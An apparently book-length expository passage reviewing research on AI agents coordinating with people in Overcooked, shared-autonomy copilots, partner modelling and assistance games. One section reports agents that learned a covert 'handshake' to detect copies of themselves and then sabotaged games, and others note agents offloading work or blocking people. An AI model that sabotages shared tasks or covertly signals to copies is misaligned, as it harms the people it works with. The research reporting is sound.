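The five layouts make coordination difficult in different ways. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a shorter route to some jobs than to others. Coordination Ring is a loop in which cooks going opposite ways block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks work more efficiently if they pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

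Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing each layout online. They kept about 16 games for most layouts and 12 for Forced Coordination, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games in half and trained a neural network on each half by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict a person's action from a description of the situation. Both networks are black-box human models, like the ones in the merging experiment. The researchers used one as a training partner and the other, the "proxy human", only in tests.

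The first agent learned by self-play, with a copy of itself standing in for the human partner, and PPO improved its policy from the shared reward. The second came from population-based training, in which a group of agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best performers replace the worst. The third began in self-play and gradually switched to the cloned human as its partner. For this agent, Carroll and colleagues put the cloned network inside the environment and treated its choices as part of the dynamics, so PPO was learning in a single-agent world like the doorway robot's, with the network in the person's place. The three agents trained with different stand-ins for the human, but none represented its partner as somebody with goals.

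### Why a partner's mistake hurts in a shared task

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and the video game Dota, but it fails with a human partner in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small game trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, and then the person does.

In the first tree, the players compete, and whatever the agent gains, the person loses. The agent goes right because it expects the person to reply with the move that gives the agent 3, which is more than it expects from going left. If the person chooses the other move by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the second tree, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because it expects the person to follow with the move that leads to 8, the best outcome in the tree. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome.

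The general reason is visible in what each kind of agent calculates. Let R(a,h) be the agent's reward when it chooses a and the person chooses h:

Competitive game: V = max_a min_h R(a,h)

Shared reward: V = max_a max_h R(a,h)

In the competitive game, the agent has already assumed the most damaging reply, so it gets at least V however the other player responds. With a shared reward, V is the most the pair can get, and they reach it only if the person does exactly what the agent expects.

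Suppose the right-hand branch of the shared tree offers 3 and 7, and the person picks the better option with probability p on either side. Going left is worth 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p, and going right is worth 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p, so left is better only if p is above 2/3. An agent that has practised with a faultless copy of itself will go left. If it has practised with an imitation of somebody who errs two times in five, it will go right, which is the correct choice for that person. The same learning algorithm can produce both behaviours without any concept of a mistake.

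Coordination can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. Two copies of an agent may settle on always walking clockwise round the ring. This is a convention, an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, since walking anticlockwise would have worked equally well. A person who walks anticlockwise is also playing sensibly, but will meet the agent head-on.

### Playing with real people

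In simulation, the self-play and population agents scored very well with partners of their own kind but much worse with the proxy human. They struggled even to match the score that the cloned human model achieved with the same proxy. The agent trained with the cloned human model did much better, though not as well as one trained directly with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners on two layouts. One planner assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan and replanned after every step, like the replanning robot in Dragan's route puzzles. Its score also dropped sharply with the proxy human, partly because it expected its partner to move faster than people do. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well. When it used the cloned network to predict the proxy instead, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. The two networks had learned from the same kind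 of data, so even a modest error in the human model was enough to make a near-optimal planner fail.

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people for the user study and assigned each to one of the three learning agents for all five layouts. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The effect of agent type was significant, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01, and in follow-up tests the human-model agent outperformed the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect that real people, unlike the proxy, worked out what the self-play agents were doing and adjusted to it.

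The researchers' observations of play support this, although they present them as speculation. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually acted as if players would move in only one direction during a given part of the task. They collided with people repeatedly until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, the agents kept to one delivery route even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear.

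The human-model agent was more flexible, but it did not always give way to the person. When it carried onions, it tended to follow the person's choice of direction. When it was fetching a soup, it took the shorter path even if somebody was in the way. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the researchers made the cloned network take a random action after three steps in the same position, because it sometimes got stuck. An agent that did not move aside for such a partner would often have found the way clear a moment later.

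In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, this agent also learned to leave most of the hard work to the human model. The reward did not penalize this, because a soup is worth 20 points no matter which player carries the onions.

The cloned human is a fixed network, so an agent trained only with it never plays with a partner who adapts. Real players anticipate an agent's habits after a few minutes, but this agent cannot learn to make use of their adaptation. Carroll and colleagues suggest retraining the network on games between people and the current agent. Researchers could also model how people learn.

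Carroll and colleagues also raised another explanation for their main result. The cloned network acts more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with it exposes the learner to more situations. This variety, rather than the network's resemblance to people, may have produced the improvement. They thought this unlikely because population training should also increase robustness, yet it failed in the same way. But they conceded that a sufficiently wide range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

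### Training partners made without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that training partners need to be varied, but that this variety doesn't have to come from people. In their method, fictitious co-play, they first train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting network, so that the agents can arrive at different conventions. They save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. Then they train a new agent to do well with all 96 saved versions. These partners no longer change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

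Including the less skilled versions in training more than doubled the agent's score with a cloned human as its test partner. The pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per episode, compared with 4.7 when the agent trained only with fully trained partners. People in the later user study moved much less than self-play agents do, so their behavior would have been unlike what an agent trained only with experts had encountered.

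In that study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute episodes with a mix of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model cloned from human play. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per layout and used half of the data for the training partner, while Carroll and colleagues had about eight games for theirs. The smaller data set did not obviously hurt the method, which did better than in the original results on three layouts and worse on two. But the study compares varied artificial partners with a single crude imitation of a person. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining diversity with human-like play.

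Different random starts do not guarantee different conventions, either. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how different two conventions are by how badly they work together. If players from two teams can swap places without losing points, the differences between the teams are superficial. Their method, CoMeDi, trains each new convention πₙ to minimise

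L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + αJ(πₙ, π*) − βJ_M(πₙ, π*)

J is the expected score of a pair, and π* is whichever earlier convention works best with the new one. The first term rewards the new convention for scoring well with a copy of itself, and the second penalises it for scoring well with π*.

Agents trained with only those two terms learned to test whether a partner was a copy of themselves. A cook could put a plate in an odd place, where a copy would pick it up. If the plate stayed there, the cook sabotaged the game to lower the joint score. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. The third term, J_M, removes the incentive to sabotage. It comes from games that begin with a mixture of partners and switch without notice to ordinary self-play, so an agent that sabotages the early part loses points later. In a simple game played on a line, stepping off the line ended the game with a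 large penalty. Agents trained without J_M did this in 16% of games with the earlier convention, while those trained with a large enough β never did.

Twenty-five people then played Coordination Ring with an agent that had learned from eight such conventions. Their average score was 3.68, compared with 2.08 for the self-play agent and 3.25 for people who played with a human expert. Users complained that the self-play agent and one other agent in the comparison blocked them or stood around the onions doing nothing.

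When Sarkar and colleagues classified the situations that arose, 20 of the 25 users were closest to the first convention, which plain self-play had found. However, no user followed any convention perfectly, so an agent trained only on the first would still often have met unfamiliar behaviour.

Researchers can combine artificial partners with human data. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a generative model that produces training partners. The model can learn from simulated agents, from recordings of people, or from simulated agents first and then a limited number of recordings.

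### A partner who prefers tomatoes

Fictitious co-play and CoMeDi vary how partners pursue a high score, but they do not produce partners with other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in a layout called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can fill orders for soup made of three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup requires many extra moves, so all the partners trained by fictitious co-play learned to cook only onion soup. The agent trained with those partners learned to do the same.

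A person who dislikes onions may start filling a pot with tomatoes. The agent ignores this and adds onions to the same pot, which ruins the soup because a soup with mixed ingredients is worth nothing. It does this because it has had no practice with somebody who behaves this way. It is not sacrificing the person's preference for a higher score, since both cooks lose points.

The remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner a reward function of its own:

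R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = wᵀφ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w set how much each event adds to or subtracts from the partner's reward, R_w. The researchers draw the weights at random and train each partner to maximise its R_w alongside an agent that maximises the ordinary game reward. They then discard near-duplicates and add partners that do aim for a high score, for a total of 36. Finally, they use all 36 partners to train the agent that will play with people.

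Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium of the game, so in principle the method can produce any partner who does not adapt. But the researchers have to choose the events in φ by hand, and to model a cook who mostly minds being crowded, they would need to include an event for crowding.

With a scripted partner who only put tomatoes into pots, the new agent scored 277.9, while the other three agents scored between 15.6 and 23.3. With real people in Distant Tomato, it made an average of 0.21 wrong additions to pots that already contained tomatoes, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. It also added a tomato correctly an average of 1.41 times, which the others never did.

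The hidden rewards shape the training partners, but the final agent still maximises only the game's score. It helps the tomato cook because finishing a tomato soup is the best way to score with that partner. Other scripted partners in the same tests kept putting onions or dishes on the counters. In Counter Circuit, the agent scored higher with them than its rivals did, with 107.5 against at most 88.9 for the onion partner and 78.5 against at most 57.2 for the dish partner. These scores count the soups the pair served, so they don't measure whether the agent helped or hindered its partner's efforts to put onions or dishes on the counters.

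An agent also has to discover which kind of partner it has. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) present the Coordination Transformer, which uses the neural-network architecture behind modern language models. Its input is the current situation and a record of up to five earlier episodes with the same partner. The researchers used Yu and colleagues' method to create 36 partners with hidden preferences, each with an agent trained to respond to it. They trained the transformer by imitation to predict the matching agent's actions. Its weights stay fixed during play, but its behaviour changes as the record does. The record serves the same purpose as the extra variable v in the first section, which identified the human policy an agent was facing.

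When Wang and colleagues suddenly replaced a partner with one who had different preferences, the transformer recovered within six episodes, averaging 3.67. Giving it more than five episodes of history made it perform worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to old episodes that no longer match the partner's current behavior, which suggests that the transformer would still have difficulty with people who change quickly.

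### New kitchens as well as new partners

Carroll and colleagues had proposed testing their rival explanation by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens and seeing whether self-play then works. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) carried out a version of this test in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their program can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the cooks can complete the task. They trained an agent in these kitchens for 3 billion steps, always with a copy of itself and never on the five standard layouts.

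A pair that always cooks in the same kitchen can succeed by memorising a sequence of movements. Memorising is little use when the pots, onions and walls are in different places each time, so the agent has to learn something more general. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned norms, such as avoiding collisions, that also help with an unfamiliar partner.

Eighty people tested the agents, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. With these human partners, the cross-environment agent scored higher than self-play and fictitious co-play agents that had trained on those layouts. It scored lower than E3T, another agent trained on those layouts. E3T trains by self-play with some randomness in its partner's actions and uses an additional network to predict what the partner will do. On 100 new kitchens in simulation, E3T and fictitious co-play scored zero.

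These results support the idea that much of the benefit of a human training partner comes from variety, because the cross-environment agent had trained with neither people nor imitations of them. But Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that training in varied environments does not reliably remove private conventions. They used a simpler game in which two agents had to reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there together. With new goal locations and an unfamiliar partner, the cross-environment agent scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with both varied environments and varied partners.

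To make that second agent, Zhang and colleagues first train several agents by self-play across many environments. They keep early, middle and late versions of six of them, and then train a new agent with these partners, again across many environments. The new agent also learns to predict the next state from its history and its own action:

J_total = J_score − λL_pred

L_pred measures the agent's error in predicting the next state, and λ sets how much that error counts. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner. Recurrent agents, whose networks carry information from one step to the next, can develop models of their partners even without a prediction term. When the researchers removed the term in this study, scores with unfamiliar artificial partners fell.

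This agent is a borderline case between model-free and model-based learning because it learns to predict the world but does not plan with its predictions. PPO still trains its policy from reward, and the prediction task affects the policy only by shaping the network they share. A simple classifier could identify from the network's internal state whether the partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. The agent also adapted its behaviour to the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needed one more onion and a closer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to use the closer pot, which was more efficient if the partner added the last onion. With a beginner, it tended to fill the other pot itself, so that at least one soup would cook.

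In the user study, 73 participants each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent achieved the highest average score, and participants rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way than the others. The six agents did not include E3T or any agent trained on human games. The results are therefore good evidence for combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but they don't show what a good human model would add.

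### Good scores and good partners

The game score measures only how many soups a team delivers, so it doesn't show whether the cooks shared the work or one of them did most of it. Collisions affect the score only by wasting time. Several of the user studies therefore asked people about their partners, and the answers do not always agree with the scores.

In the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as many soups with an agent trained with a behavior-cloned model of a human as with one trained in a population of agents. The difference was not significant, but people preferred the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.003). One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got stuck until the person moved.

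Jha and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between scores and ratings. E3T scored higher, but participants rated the cross-environment agents better across seven questions. The difference was significant for a version that had trained further on the test layout. The cross-environment agent also had the fewest collisions with people. Jha and colleagues observed that it was better at getting out of the player's way, even when this reduced the reward. It may also have lost points by adapting to people who were playing badly, in which case some of what made it a good partner lowered its score.

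The user study by Wang and colleagues shows a similar mismatch. Each of 36 participants played eight consecutive rounds of Coordination Ring with each of four agents. The imitation agent in the table had copied the same expert responders as the Coordination Transformer did, but it could not use a record of earlier play. The maximum-entropy agent had trained with a population of agents that received a bonus for behaving differently from one another.

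| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Participants who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Transformer | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The transformer came first on every measure. The imitation agent outscored hidden-utility self-play by about ten points but received lower ratings for both collaboration and adaptivity. The weak result for hidden-utility self-play also shows how much the layout matters. Cooks in Coordination Ring can't choose between onions and tomatoes, and Yu and colleagues had found no clear advantage for their method there either.

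Ratings come closer to human utility than a soup count does, but they cover only what the researchers ask. Zhang and colleagues asked participants whether the agent adapted, acted consistently, seemed human-like, got in the way or caused frustration, and how they rated its coordination and their own enjoyment. They did not ask whether people had been able to cook the way they wanted. The ratings were also collected after training and had no effect on any agent's reward, much like the measure of the volunteer's effort in the balancing task. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known, fixed reward and cannot guarantee a policy that fits its partners' preferences or welfare. They suggest using human preference data to adjust and filter agents before release.

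The instructions given to participants can also hide a preference. Yu and colleagues first let their 60 volunteers play freely and rank the agents by helpfulness. The volunteers clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden-utility partners. The researchers then asked them to get the highest possible score, and caution that people might respond by simply adopting the agent's strategy. When people cooked onions in Distant Tomato in this second stage, all four agents scored between 325 and 344. Anyone who would rather have made tomato soup but had given up trying would look like a successful partner in those scores.

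## Sharing the controls with a human pilot

When a person and an agent steer the same machine, the agent receives the person's commands directly instead of only seeing their effects on the environment. It can use those commands without representing what the person is trying to do. Roboticists call this shared autonomy. The usual designs infer the person's goal and then help to reach it, which requires a model of how the machine moves, a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards each one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine built an assistant that needs none of these (*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Their results are the strongest case for treating a person as part of the environment.

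### A copilot without a model of the pilot

Reddy and colleagues call the person the pilot and the agent the copilot. At every step the copilot receives one list of numbers, s̃ = [s, a_H], which joins the vehicle's state, s, to the pilot's current command, a_H. They write that to the agent the user is "part of the external environment", and they compare the command to a sensor's output. The copilot learns action values Q(s̃,a) from this list by Q-learning, with a neural network in place of the table.

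The commands matter because the pilot can see things that the copilot can't. The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot's state includes the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the location of the flags. If pilots tend to press left when the flags are on the left, moving left after that command leads to reward more often, and the learned values come to reflect this. The copilot learns this without being told that there is a landing site or that the pilot wants to reach it.

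An ordinary Q-learning agent would now take the action with the highest value. The copilot takes the acceptable action closest to what the pilot asked for:

a = arg max f(a, a_H), over all actions with Q′(s̃,a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s̃,a*)

Here a* is the action with the highest value, and Q′ is an action's value minus the value of the worst available action. Without this subtraction, no action could pass the test when all the values are negative. The function f counts how many parts of an action match the command. In Lunar Lander, an action has two parts, steering (left, right or off) and the main engine (on or off).

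The tolerance α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much value the copilot will give up to follow the pilot. Suppose the craft is falling fast and the pilot steers left with the engine off. The values in this table are invented.

| Action | Q | Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 50 | 100 |
| Left, engine on | 40 | 90 |
| Right, engine on | 20 | 70 |
| No steering, engine off | −15 | 35 |
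| Left, engine off (the pilot's command) | −20 | 30 |
| Right, engine off | −50 | 0 |

With α = 0.6, an action needs a Q′ of at least 40, so only the three with the engine on pass. The copilot executes "left, engine on" because it is the closest of these to the pilot's command. This keeps the pilot's steering but adds an engine burn. With α = 0.8, the threshold drops to 20 and the copilot executes the pilot's own command. With α = 0, only the best action passes, and the craft stops moving left.

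People steer by watching what their commands do. If the copilot often ignored those commands, pilots could no longer correct themselves, and the copilot could learn less from them. Keeping the copilot's actions close to the pilot's commands also limits the damage early in training, when the learned value estimates are still poor.

The rule can also protect intentions that the copilot never encountered in training. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018), an article for a wider audience, gives the example of a drone pilot who is following a herd of animals and decides to concentrate on one that seems injured. Suppose the copilot's training never included this aim. Its values then give no reason to turn towards the injured animal, but if turning is only slightly worse by those values, the command passes the test and the drone turns. The copilot only has to rate each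 step of the pilot's plan as tolerable.

That protection covers only movements that the copilot has learned to value above the threshold. The copilot replaces any other movement, whether it was a slip or the purpose of the manoeuvre. The rule also compares single actions, so it can't account for a step that scores badly on its own but would make sense as part of a longer plan.

### Known and unknown parts of the reward

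Reddy and colleagues split the copilot's reward in two:

R = R_general + R_feedback

The designers write R_general in advance to cover things that nearly any pilot would want, such as keeping the craft level. R_feedback depends on the pilot's private aim. The copilot observes only the value of R_feedback, which may be a single signal of success or failure at the end of a flight. In Lunar Lander, R_general penalised speed and tilt, while R_feedback gave a large reward for landing at the intended site and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen.

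The division makes training with people practical. Q-learning needs many trials, so the researchers first trained the copilot in simulation without a pilot and then refined it on flights with one. The division also lets the pilot influence the reward, which the driver in the merging experiment and the cooks could not do.

In these studies, though, the pilots did not choose their goals. The landing site was random, and in the later drone study the researchers told each pilot which object to film. An experimenter watched and pressed a button if the camera pointed at that object. The reward matched what the pilots wanted only to the extent that they had adopted the task they were given.

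### Landing a spacecraft and a drone

The researchers began with simulated pilots. One was a trained pilot that kept repeating its last action, as a person with slow reactions might. Another sometimes took random actions. A third fired the side thrusters towards the landing site but never used the main engine.

| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
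|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change action | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Sometimes takes a wrong action | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Only steers towards the site | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The copilot alone, without information about where the site was, succeeded in 2.6% of flights and crashed in 15.6%. A tolerance of about 0.5 worked best with the first two pilots. For the pilot that only steered, the best tolerance was 0, because its commands helped indicate where the site was but were disastrous when followed directly.

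Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The tolerance was 0.6 while a player was pressing keys and 0 otherwise. With the copilot, every participant landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Reddy and colleagues show the human rates only as bars in a chart, but the tests are strong evidence of an effect (F(1,11) = 165.0 for successes and 260.0 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001).

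The teams also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too, presumably because a tolerant copilot lets some bad commands through. Players said that the copilot was good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and that it stabilised the craft so aggressively that the descent became slow. The penalty on speed in R_general would explain the slow descent.

In the second study, four people flew a real drone using only the view from its camera. They had to land on a small pad within 30 seconds with the camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot received the pad's position but not which object the camera had to face. Each person flew 20 times alone and 20 times with help. Pilots rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with help, and the differences in success and crash rates were again significant (p < 0.01 for both).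 The researchers call this evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants.

In the drone study, the tolerance was 1 when the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the copilot never altered a command and flew the drone only when the pilot released the keys. Pilots learned to turn the camera towards the object first and then leave the landing to the copilot. This is closer to taking turns than to the blending in the lander example, and the success depended partly on people working out how to use the copilot.

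In simulations, inferring the pilot's goal still worked better than feeding in raw commands when the copilot had the list of possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the pilot. The tasks were also small. A landing site is one position along a line, and the camera had four possible targets, whereas PPO fails with the very large set of goals that the Minecraft assistant faces in the next section.

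### Copilots that correct small movements

Later systems rely even less on guessing the pilot's aim. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), one copilot serves all the simulated pilots and trains without knowing the specific task. Only the pilots receive a reward for reaching the goal, so the copilot has no goal of its own to pull the pilot towards.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a real robot arm. Twelve novices fitted gears and pegs by remote control, and four experienced operators threaded nuts, with clearances of less than a millimetre. The copilot, trained by PPO, adds a correction of limited size to each command, so the person still directs the larger movement. The copilot raised the novices' success rate and made the experienced operators faster.

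For training, Sha and colleagues replaced the person with a program that searches a recording of the operator, less than five minutes long, for similar moments and repeats what the operator did next, with some random variation. This very simple black-box human model relies on people moving in much the same way with or without help. That is plausible for threading a nut, but the drone pilots flew differently once they had a copilot.

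People also care about how much control they keep. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* describes a copilot that learns from expert demonstrations instead of reward. It steps in to keep the pilot out of states that are bad for any goal. Participants landing the simulated spacecraft reported more autonomy with it and preferred it to flying alone and traditional shared control.

### The pilot's own skill

A copilot that follows every reasonable command can still harm the pilot in a way that neither part of the reward registers. If it quietly corrects a mistake and the landing goes well, the pilot may conclude that the mistaken command was right. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed assistance that takes such learning into account. For each state s, they estimate how much a person could gain from practising there:

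φ(s) = expected task reward with help from s − expected task reward without help from s

The difference is small where the person already manages alone and where the task is so hard that help achieves little. The planner then prefers routes with a high score

J = w₁ · (average φ along the route) + w₂ · (task reward)

The method was first tested against several others, including the copilot of Reddy and colleagues, in Lunar Lander with simulated learners. The learners performed about equally well while assisted by the method or by that copilot, but they flew better alone afterwards if the assistance had taken their learning into account.

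In the human studies, 30 people drove laps of a simulated racetrack and another 30 practised parallel parking. They drove unaided before and after practising with the new method, with ordinary blended control or alone. On the racetrack, lap times improved about five times as much after practice with the new method as after practice with blended control. Practising alone improved lap times even more, but with more than twice as many collisions. In parking, the benefit was clearest when drivers started from an angle they had not practised.

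The comparison is weaker evidence about lost skill than the paper's discussion of atrophy suggests. Most participants were university students, the experiment lasted about an hour, and it measured how much they improved, not whether experts get worse. Blended control was also a simpler method than the copilot in Lunar Lander. φ is only a proxy, since it is high wherever help makes a large difference, whether or not the person could soon manage without it. But the results do show that assistance can succeed at the task while teaching its user little, and that a designer who wants people to learn has to include learning in the objective.

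### Partner models that nobody designed

The copilot in Lunar Lander had no memory and no component for modelling people. An agent with a memory but no such component might still learn about its partner, because doing so earns reward. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this in Overcooked.

They trained a recurrent agent with PPO on the reward for delivering soup. Its partners were programs that differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and how quickly they served. The agent could not observe these speeds, but one of its actions set which of the two jobs the partner did. To score well, it had to give each partner the right job.

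To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers recorded its network's internal state during games with new partners and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from that state. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also tended to assign partners to the job they did faster, which suggests that it used the information about their speeds.

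In another test, the partner suddenly changed halfway through a game from being quick at ingredients to being quick at serving. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved the partner to the other job. Another version of the agent received information only about its own square and what it was holding. It still delivered 9.43 soups per game with partners of varying reliability, compared with 5.8 for a similar agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

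The condition in the paper's title comes from comparing agents with and without the power to assign jobs. When Mon-Williams and colleagues removed that power but still trained the agent with varied partners, the probes recovered much less information about partners' speeds, even less than from an agent trained with only one partner. The partner model was strongest in the agent that could direct the partner's work.

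A probe can succeed simply because a slow partner slows the whole kitchen, and any network with a memory will record some of that. The drop in accuracy without control over jobs is therefore better evidence of partner modeling than the accuracy itself. The pressure to model partners was also easily lost. When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned to play in a way that ignored what its partner was like. The partners were also all programs with a speed or an error rate to discover, and none had a goal that conflicted with making soup.

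### What general agents must encode

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't become good at many different tasks without learning how its environment works.

The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must observe the state fully. The transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every such goal. Anyone who can query this agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability P(s′|s,a) with an error of at most

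√( 2P(s′|s,a)(1 − P(s′|s,a)) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The method offers the agent either-or goals. For example, a general version of the doorway robot might make people step back with probability 0.95 each time it pushes. It is told either to turn left and then have people step back in at most k of its next 100 pushes, or to turn right and then have them step back in more than k. A competent robot turns towards whichever outcome is likelier. It turns right when k is 80 and left when k is 99, switching near 95. Its choices reveal the probability, even if no part of its program was built to store one. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 0.03.

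The original doorway robot had only one task, so an observer can learn far less from its policy. It pushes whenever people step back more than 90% of the time, so an observer who sees it push can infer only that the rate is above 90%. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not encode any transition probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to broadly capable agents and doesn't cover a narrow copilot. It is also consistent with the definition of model-free learning, which describes how an agent learns, not what its finished policy encodes.

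The theorem does not treat people separately, so it covers them only where the folded transition function P̃ from the first section meets its assumptions. It covers a person with one fixed habit like any other part of the environment. People who remember or learn break the assumptions. An injury that never heals also breaks them, because it makes some states unreachable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only in part, but it still assumes that probabilities are fixed and that every state remains reachable.

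The theorem also leaves a gap for rare events, which matters for safety. If one push in 1,000 causes a serious fall, the same n and δ allow an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still encode nothing about the fall.

### Prediction without concern

Even a general agent that encoded every transition probability exactly would model the frightened person in the doorway and the willing one identically, because both step back 95 times in 100. The environments in the theorem have no reward function for the agent or anyone else, so the extracted model describes what will happen after each action but not whether it is good or bad for the people involved. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

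The cooking agent with the clearest model of its partner used that model to decide which job the partner should do. This was harmless because the partner was a program and both were rewarded for the soup. The agent would have given the same job to a human who was quick at chopping but tired of it. In the driving experiments, however, the estimate of where a person could improve helped the person, because the designers counted the person's learning in the score.

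Richens and colleagues see a safety benefit in their result, because if capable agents always contain world models, overseers could extract these models and use them to check an agent's plans, including for harm to people. From the doorway robot's model, overseers would learn that one push in 20 ends in a collision, which is worth knowing before the robot goes into a hospital. They would still have to find out elsewhere how much people mind stepping aside.

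## Helping a builder whose goal the assistant cannot see

The doorway robot could watch a thousand people step aside without learning how much any of them minded. In an assistance game, this kind of ignorance lowers the assistant's reward, because the person and the assistant share a single reward that depends on something only the person knows. The assistant can therefore do well only if the person does too.

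### A shared reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a human and a robot. In each state s, the person takes action a_H, the assistant takes action a_R, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The reward parameters θ stand for what the person wants, such as the design of a house. The game begins with a draw of θ and the starting state from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. The assistant does not observe the reward and chooses its actions based on the states and actions it has observed so far, so it has to work out θ from what the person does.

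The assistant always aims to increase the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the person likes. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If somebody wants coffee in the morning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't want the robot to want coffee too.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of their examples, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

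Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who acts as if no robot were there makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, uses the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

### Folding the person in with a hidden goal

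Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built on a result by Shah and colleagues (2020). If the human policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is a single-agent problem with a hidden state. The derivation is the same as for P̃ in the first section, except that θ stays in the formulas. Write π_H(h|s,θ) for the probability that a person with goal θ takes action h in state s. Averaging over the person's actions gives

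P̃(s′|s,θ,a) = Σ_h π_H(h|s,θ) P(s′|s,a,h)

r̃(s,θ,a) = Σ_h π_H(h|s,θ) R(s,h,a;θ)

The full state is now (s,θ), where θ is the person's goal and never changes. Because the assistant never sees θ, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The person is still part of the environment, but their hidden goal affects both what they do and the value of the assistant's actions.

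The assistant can keep a belief b(θ), the probability it gives to each possible goal, and update it whenever the person acts:

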